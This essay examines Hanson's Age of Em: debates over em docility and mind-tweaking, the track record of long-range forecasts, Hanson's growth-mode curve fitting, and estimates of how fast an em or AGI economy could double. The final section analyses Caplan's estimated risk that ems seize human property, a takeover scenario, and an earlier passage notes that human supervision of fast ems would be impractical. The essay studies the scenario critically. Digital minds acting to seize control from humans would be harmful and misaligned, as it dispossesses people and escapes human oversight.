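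The first scans would destroy the brain, so Hanson points out in *Caplan Debate Status* that the first ems would be either volunteers who expect decent treatment or murder victims. He admits in *The Future of Slavery* that this gives limited protection. If the law allowed slavery, copies of one productive captive could fill a whole sector, just as copies of one willing lawyer could fill a profession. But supervision would be harder than Caplan suggests. Peter McCluskey noted in a comment on Caplan's post that a human owner who checks on ems once a day leaves them alone for about three years of their own time, like sailors on the longest voyages of past centuries. The overseers would therefore have to be ems too.

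Hanson and Caplan disagree less about docility than they seem to. Hanson says in *The Future of Slavery* that research on hiring puts little emphasis on it. But he told Fitch that large organisations already select for people who do as they are told, and that ems will probably be more conformist and less creative than people today. Ems seem likely to be more submissive than we are, but Caplan has given much less reason to think that they would have almost no personality.

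### Tweaked minds and efficient institutions

Alexander is more worried about what employers would do to the copies after choosing them. Hanson suggests that many ems might accept a tweak that suppresses sexual desire. Alexander replies in *Book Review* that a high enough dose of the antidepressant Paxil already does this, and he expects the tweak to spread almost at once. He adds that employers could give ems simulated stimulants, which would have no bodily side effects and could act only on selected parts of the brain. Worse, an employer might control an em's reward centre and make it want nothing except its current task. Researchers could test all this on thousands of identical copies and reload any they damaged.

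Hanson replies in *Alexander on Age of Em* that human traits exist because they helped our ancestors compete, so employers would do better to repurpose them than remove them. Breaks raise output even among motivated workers. People whose minds wander notice hidden problems, people who attend to office politics often beat those who only do their tasks, and love helps hold relationships together.

This is a good argument about careers, but it is weaker for a copy that exists for an hour and has little time for office politics or love. Hanson expects short-lived copies to do most em work. Copying also makes research on tweaks very profitable. A reader replying to Hanson pointed out that an em needing 10% less processing power for the same work could take over an industry. Hanson already assumes 1,000 useful tweaks in his wage forecast, which makes his assumption that ems stay recognisably human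 somewhat less plausible.

Alexander also calls it dangerous to assume that competition produces efficient institutions. John Watkins, an engineer who published predictions in 1900, thought that English would drop the letters C, X and Q, but it has kept all three. Hanson expects competition among ems to weed out inefficient practices faster than competition does today. He gives several pages to prediction markets, in which people bet on future events and the prices serve as forecasts. He has promoted these markets for decades and knows that an efficient practice may still not be adopted. *Is This Economist Too Far Ahead of His Time?* (Wescott, 2016) describes one such market that he worked on for the US defence research agency. In 2003, months before it was due to open, senators objected and the project collapsed.

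Baum thinks readers learn little about ems from these pages, in which Hanson mainly promotes his favourite reforms for today. Baum also finds some of the extrapolation strained, such as a claim about the benefits of large em cities for which Hanson cites a popular article on Amazon's data centres. Baum concludes that different authors would often reach different conclusions on the same topic.

Hanson told Fitch that he guards against this by applying only basic, consensus results to a scenario long standard in science fiction. But the consensus seldom settles which result applies. Hanson and Caplan work in the same economics department and start from the same premise, yet Hanson predicts ems with families and religions and Caplan predicts docile property. Hanson wrote at Overcoming Bias that the two of them would make little progress until other economists joined in. A fair test of Baum's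 complaint would be to have several economists work separately from the same list of assumptions.

### The record of past forecasts

Hanson defends the attempt by pointing to forecasts that succeeded. In a passage that Alexander quotes, Hanson cites a 2013 study by Charbonneau and colleagues, who compared a thousand published technology forecasts with what happened. The forecasts gave dates for technical milestones and did significantly better than chance, even 10 to 25 years ahead. Hanson also cites *The Year 2000*, a 1967 book by Herman Kahn and Anthony Wiener. A later assessment found the book 80% right about computing and communications and 50% right about other technology. Hanson adds that it predicted population accurately.

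These are real successes, but they mostly concern dates, quantities and inventions, and extend at most about three decades ahead. The statistical result is also less secure than it sounds, because a journal article from the same year by Fye, Charbonneau and colleagues concluded that long-term technology forecasts did worse than random guesses.

Watkins comes closer to what Hanson is trying to do, since he described everyday life a century ahead. Hanson says Watkins did a good job on many basic features of society, but Alexander judged only eight of the 28 predictions even somewhat correct. Watkins foresaw telephone calls to anywhere in the world and cameras that send pictures across it. But he also expected strawberries the size of apples, the extinction of all insects, and cities with no traffic at street level. He did best when he predicted that people would have a technology slightly beyond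 those of his day.

Hanson's last example is Xanadu, a project to build a system of linked documents, in which he took part from 1984 to 1993. He says its members correctly anticipated many key aspects of the Web. This example is the closest to his own method, because the members began with one technology and asked what would follow. But he cites no outside assessment of their forecasts, and their social forecast did badly. According to Wescott, the idea was that links would lead readers to contrary evidence, so that the best evidence would become impossible to ignore and rational exchange would increasingly govern debate. The Web has links, but they have not had that effect.

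Later reviews have not produced much firmer evidence. Luke Muehlhauser (2019), in *How Feasible Is Long-range Forecasting?*, studied forecasts of ten years or more for the grantmaker Open Philanthropy and found it hard to learn much from them. The forecasts were often too vague to judge, seldom included confidence levels, and were difficult to check even when precise. Muehlhauser also observed that most arguments for or against long-range forecasting consist of a few chosen examples, as does much of Hanson's list. Holden Karnofsky reached a milder verdict in 2022, in *The Track Record of Futurists Seems … Fine*, after commissioning scores for predictions by the science-fiction writers Asimov, Clarke and Heinlein. Those were also separate predictions, so they provide little evidence about whether anyone can work out a whole society in advance.

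### The price of detail

If a scenario contains 31 independent claims, each with an 80% chance of being true, the chance that all of them are true is 0.8^31, or about one in a thousand. Hanson counts about 35 claims on the five pages that Caplan checked, and he puts the chance of his exact scenario at "much less than one in a thousand".

Readers tend to find a detailed story more convincing because it is easier to imagine, although each added detail can only make the whole less probable. Psychologists call this mistake the conjunction fallacy, and Sandberg notes that critics of scenario planning have long warned about it. Hanson told Fitch that he worries about persuading people in this way. In his defence, he says he offers each detail tentatively and almost never combines several to reach a further conclusion, so a reader can reject any one and keep most of the rest.

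The arithmetic partly supports Hanson, since about 25 of the 31 claims in the example still come true on average, and a forecast can guide action without being right about everything. His 1994 advice to hold shares and property as well as a job follows from the fall in wages alone, so it would stand even if his claims about ems' beliefs and marriages were wrong.

But many of the forecasts depend on the same assumptions. Hanson expects low wages to bring back the conformity and religious pressure of farming societies, so if wages stay high, that forecast fails too. If employers copy only docile people, or remove most human desires from the copies, his forecasts about clans, romance and identity all fail. At Econlib (2016), Caplan put the book at about the 20th percentile of academic work for accuracy and at the 99th or higher for its number of forecasts, and wished that Hanson had spent far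 more time on the foundations. His percentiles are guesses, but the advice is sound, because better evidence about whom employers would copy, and how far they could alter the copies, would bear on dozens of the details.

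## How fast the em economy grows and how long the era lasts

Hanson expects the em economy to double about once a month. Caplan, writing at Econlib, called this the book's "single craziest claim". The world economy now doubles about every fifteen years, so Hanson is predicting growth roughly 180 times as fast.

Hanson expects the em economy to grow quickly mainly because factories could make workers. In his blog post *The Labor-From-Factories Explosion*, he says that factories today can usually double physical capital, such as machines and tools, in a few weeks to a few months. But the human workforce grows far more slowly, and extra machines are of little use without people to run them, so most growth has to come from innovation. Ems run on manufactured hardware, so once they can do nearly every job, factories can make workers as well as machines.

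In a textbook formula, output is K^0.3 × L^0.7, where K is capital and L is labour. If L is fixed, doubling K raises output by about 23% (2^0.3 ≈ 1.23). If factories make both, they can double K and L together, which doubles output, and the extra output can be invested in the next doubling. Economists call this an AK model, because output is a constant, A, times capital. An economy that reinvests a share s of its output then grows at a steady rate of s × A, minus the rate at which capital wears out, even without new ideas.

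Hanson thinks that fast minds add little to growth by themselves. Running costs rise with speed, so an em running at 1,000 times human speed needs about as much hardware as 1,000 ems at human speed, and does about as much work. He expects stronger competition and the greater importance of computers to speed growth somewhat, but he thinks growth will be faster mainly because factories can make labour.

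### Two million years of growth

The AK model doesn't give a growth rate until someone supplies numbers, and Hanson took one estimate of the rate from history. In *Long-Term Growth As A Sequence of Exponential Modes* (1998), he fitted curves to a series of world output estimates from two million BC to the present. Most of the 54 data points come from the economic historian Brad DeLong, who estimated ancient output from population, since most people then lived near subsistence. Hanson distrusted DeLong's figures before 10,000 BC and replaced them with two newer estimates of population, about ten thousand people at the start of the series and half a million around 750,000 BC.

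Hanson treats this history as a sequence of growth modes, long periods of roughly steady growth. If the old mode produces x and the new one y, he sets total output at (x^a + y^a)^(1/a). When a is 1, total output is the sum of x and y. A larger a makes the switch between modes sharper, and a value close to zero makes it very gradual. The best fit has three economic modes, and he adds the earlier growth of animal brains for comparison.

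| Mode | Doubling time | Began to dominate | Speed-up over the previous mode | Doublings of output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Animal brains | 34 million years | 550 million BC | Unknown | 16 (brain size) |
| Hunting | 224,000 years | 2 million BC | About 150 times | 8.9 |
| Farming | 909 years | 4856 BC | About 250 times | 7.6 |
| Industry | 6.3 years | AD 2020 | About 145 times | More than 9.2 |

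The fitted value of a is 2.4 for the change to farming, which competed with hunting for land and labour. It is 0.094 for the change to industry, which was much more gradual. To project the next mode, Hanson assumes its speed-up will resemble one of the past three. Dividing 6.3 years by those speed-up factors gives a doubling time between 1.3 and 2.3 weeks.

The date is much less certain. If industry lasted for as many doublings of output as hunting or farming, the next mode should have arrived in 1976 or 1996. If it lasts for as many as the growth of brains, the next mode should arrive in 2072. Counting the doublings of each mode separately, rather than of total output, gives 2067, 2075 or 2120. Hanson concludes that the change could well come within a century, which is also when he expects ems. He tested the method by refitting the curve to data up to 1900. The new doubling time hardly changed,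 at 6.4 years, but the date when industry becomes dominant shifted by forty years, so he trusts the rates more than the dates.

However, the world economy has never come close to doubling in 6.3 years, the doubling time the curve implies once industry has fully taken over. In 2020, when the old and new modes are supposed to contribute equally, the formula averages their two growth rates, giving a doubling time of about 12 or 13 years. According to *On the probability distribution of long-term changes in the growth rate* (Roodman, 2020), world output took 19 years to double, from 2000 to 2019. Growth has so far been slower than the curve on which Hanson bases his projection.

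### From "days, not years" to one month

Hanson's projection of the next doubling time has also changed. In *Long-Run Growth Trends*, an email announcing his early results, Hanson (1998) put it between one month and four years. A simpler model in the later paper, which adds four exponential curves together, gives a similar range of 0.05 to 4 years. In the May 2000 version of that paper, where he preferred the three-mode fit, he wrote "weeks, not years", and in the abstract of a later version he wrote "days, not years". The book's range is one week to one month.

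The last three estimates differ less than they seem to. A doubling time of 1.3 to 2.3 weeks is 9 to 16 days, which falls inside the book's range. The upper end of that range probably comes from starting with the fifteen years the economy now takes to double, instead of the fitted 6.3, since the same speed-ups then give three to five weeks. The change from "one month to four years" to "days" is more worrying because it came from switching models. The two models fit the past almost equally well, with average errors of 1.8% and 1.7%. In the book, Hanson calls the projection "only a weak clue".

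### Poor data and a rival curve

Some critics doubt that the data can support any such curve. In *Does Economic History Point Toward a Singularity?* (2020), Ben Garfinkel calls most of the data on growth before modern times "extremely unreliable". He traced one widely used set of population estimates, for 10,000 BC to 400 BC, to a single speculative paragraph in an older book. DeLong drew on the same estimates, so Hanson's series has the same problem. Garfinkel finds Hanson's three modes the neatest alternative to steady acceleration, but thinks growth in each earlier era was more likely irregular, with a rough upper limit. If so, the farming era had no typical doubling time, 909 years or otherwise, and the speed-up factors mean little.

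Roodman prefers a single curve instead of separate growth modes. In his model, the growth rate is proportional to output raised to an estimated power of 0.55, with random shocks added. Each doubling takes about two-thirds as long as the one before, so infinitely many doublings fit into a finite time, and the median date at which output becomes infinite is 2047. Roodman knows this is physically impossible, but he takes it as a sign that the world economy is less stable than the last two centuries suggest. Hanson had tried a simpler curve of this type, which went to infinity in 2004 and had an average error of 10%.

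Roodman's curve fits the industrial revolution poorly. In his account for Open Philanthropy, he reports that when he fitted it to data up to 1700, actual output in 1820 was higher than in about 95% of the histories it generated. Output in 1870 and 1913 was also well above predictions from earlier data, while growth since 1990 has been unusually slow. Commenting on Garfinkel's post, Roodman accepts that growth may come in bursts, as Hanson thinks, but says the bursts may all be over. He also notes that Hanson's pattern would itself lead to infinity if it continued, since each mode is faster and shorter than the last. Paul Christiano, another commenter, adds that three exponential curves have more adjustable numbers than one accelerating curve, so they should fit better whether or not they are true.

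The slowdown doesn't count strongly against Hanson. AI Impacts' *Historical economic growth trends* tentatively links it to population growth, which slows as countries become rich, and notes that this limit might not apply if machines could replace human labour. But the exact speed projected for the next growth mode depends on three past ratios, one of which compares an economy with the size of animal brains. In *A note on historical economic growth*, Karnofsky sees no very strong reason for growth modes to follow a pattern, though he finds Hanson's projection a reasonable guess if they do. The history makes another large jump in growth believable, but we can't use it to tell whether the economy would double every two weeks or every two years.

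### Factories that copy themselves

Hanson's other estimate comes from manufacturing. He says that machine shops can produce goods worth as much as themselves in one to three months. He also cites a 3D printer that can make about half of its own parts in three days of constant use. If it could make the other half as quickly, it would copy itself in about a week. If the other half took ten times as long, copying would take 3 + 30 = 33 days, or about five weeks. Hanson considers the manufacturing figures and growth history together and assumes a doubling time of one month for the rest of the book.

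These examples leave out most of the economy. A machine shop buys steel, motors and electricity from other firms, and an economy that doubles every month must also double its steelworks and power stations every month. Binder (2026), in *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion*, tried to include all of this. He took the US government's tables of what 402 industries buy from one another, added the buildings and equipment each industry needs, and calculated how fast the whole system could reproduce itself if machines did all the work. With the production methods of 2017, it would double in about a year, or somewhat under two years with construction delays. If people consume half the output, doubling takes 20 months.

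Binder wrote about AI and robots, but his calculation should apply to ems too, since factories would also make the hardware they run on. He finds that even a tenfold rise in the cost of robots and chips hardly changes the result. Davidson and Hadshar (2025), in *The industrial explosion*, also estimate that automated factories could copy themselves about once a year with current technology. In his growth paper, Hanson mentions an earlier model of his in which doubling times fall to "a year or so, or even much less".

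Production would change once labour became cheap. In *The AI industrial explosion part 3 going faster*, Binder removes the offices and other facilities that only humans need, brings average factories closer to the best ones, and replaces durable machines with cheaper ones that wear out sooner. A machine built to last thirty years makes little sense in an economy that doubles every year, because it would be a negligible part of that economy for most of its life. Hanson likewise expects em capital to be less durable. These changes shorten Binder's estimated doubling time to between four and eight months, and he doubts that existing methods could make the economy grow much faster.

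An engineer commenting on Binder's post estimated that a machine shop with human staff could duplicate itself in about a year. He then reduced the estimate to five weeks, close to Hanson's doubling time of one month, mostly by assuming that everything was five times smaller. Many industrial processes run five times faster at a fifth of the size, though ovens and electric motors are exceptions. Miniature factories would suit ems, since Hanson gives a kilo-em a body about a millimetre tall, but nobody has built such factories. With known technology, a doubling time of four months to two years has much better support than one month.

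### How long the era lasts

Hanson uses the same historical pattern to estimate that the em era will last a year or two. He assumes that it will contain about as many doublings as earlier eras did. If the economy doubles every month, ten doublings take ten months, and twenty doublings, more than in any earlier era, take twenty months. He also observes that roughly the same number of humans lived in each past era, and a very large, fast em population would live that many lives quickly. He expects something else to change after that year or two but says little about what.

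Twelve doublings in a year multiply output by 2^12, or 4,096, and two years of them multiply it by about 17 million. A kilo-em would experience the em era as one or two thousand years. Each monthly doubling would take about 83 subjective years, so the economy would grow by less than 1% per subjective year. To a typical em, growth would seem slower than it does to people today.

If the economy doubled once a year instead, ten to twenty doublings would take ten to twenty calendar years. Humans would then have time to raise children and change governments during the em era. Hanson gives humans so little space because hardly anything happens to them in a year or two, and that reason would no longer hold.

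### Bottlenecks

Caplan thinks hundreds of obstacles would prevent anything like monthly doubling. Zoning rules alone might be enough, and so might shortages of natural resources or good locations. If ems were bad at any crucial task, humans would have to do it at their usual pace. He would be amazed if ems even doubled the world's annual growth rate. He also says almost all fantastic claims are false, so this one needs far better evidence than a few 3D printers and a historical pattern.

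Hanson answered at Overcoming Bias that people could have said the same before farming or industry, and he suspects that in 1850 Caplan would have given manned flight very low odds. Obstacles probably delayed farming and industry, but people eventually overcame them. Hanson expects obstacles to delay the em economy too, and says his book is mainly about what happens afterwards. A city or nation that removed the obstacles first might quickly dominate the world, which gives governments a strong reason to remove them.

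In his rejoinder to Hanson, Caplan argued that an economy doubling every month has to overcome "an accelerating series of bottlenecks", not just one set. He would accept a 1% chance of ems within a century, but he thought one in a million was a generous estimate of the chance that ems, if they came, would make the economy double monthly. He predicted that at least 95% of economists who study growth empirically would agree with him.

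Caplan makes a good point about accelerating bottlenecks. An economy that doubles monthly grows 64-fold in the six months it takes to build a factory, and 4,096-fold during a year's wait for a permit. Binder argues that if humans still had to do one task in twenty, production could grow twentyfold before it needed more workers, because people freed from other work could do those tasks. At one doubling a month, though, production would reach that limit in a little over four months.

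But these delays mostly show that a month is too short a doubling time, not that growth would stay near today's rate. Binder finds that mining is only about 1% of output, so even much more expensive minerals would slow growth little. Binder also finds that replacing fossil fuels at today's costs would lengthen the doubling time to about two years, but growth would still be more than seven times as fast as now. Caplan's probability of one in a million looks far too low for a forecast that might be wrong by a factor of ten or so. His doubt that ems would even double the growth rate looks harder to defend than his doubt about a doubling time of a month.

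### The risk to humans

Caplan's estimate of a 40% yearly risk that ems seize human property depends on how many em generations fit into a calendar year. He puts the risk at 0.5% per generation, so the chance of at least one seizure in n generations is 1 − 0.995^n, which reaches 40% at about 100 generations. Kilo-ems go through only about 33 generations of 30 years in a calendar year, which makes the risk about 15%. To reach 40%, ems would have to run three times as fast or have ten-year generations.

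Even 30 years may be too short for an em generation, since Hanson expects ems to remain competitive for up to a few subjective centuries. With 100-year generations, the annual risk is about 5%. But a longer em era would increase the total risk. With 30-year generations, the risk is about 28% over two calendar years and 81% over ten, so slower economic growth could leave humans in more danger.

The 0.5% figure is invented, and the calculation assumes that every generation poses the same independent risk. Caplan argues that the seizure follows from Hanson's picture, though he himself expects docile ems and doesn't predict a seizure. Hanson repeated that he offered hope, not assurance, and admitted that he could say little about what happens to humans after the first year or two. Caplan then asked him whether the argument was wrong and, if so, why. A 15% chance of losing everything within a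 year is compatible with reasonable hope, but not with the comfortable retirement that Hanson describes for most humans.
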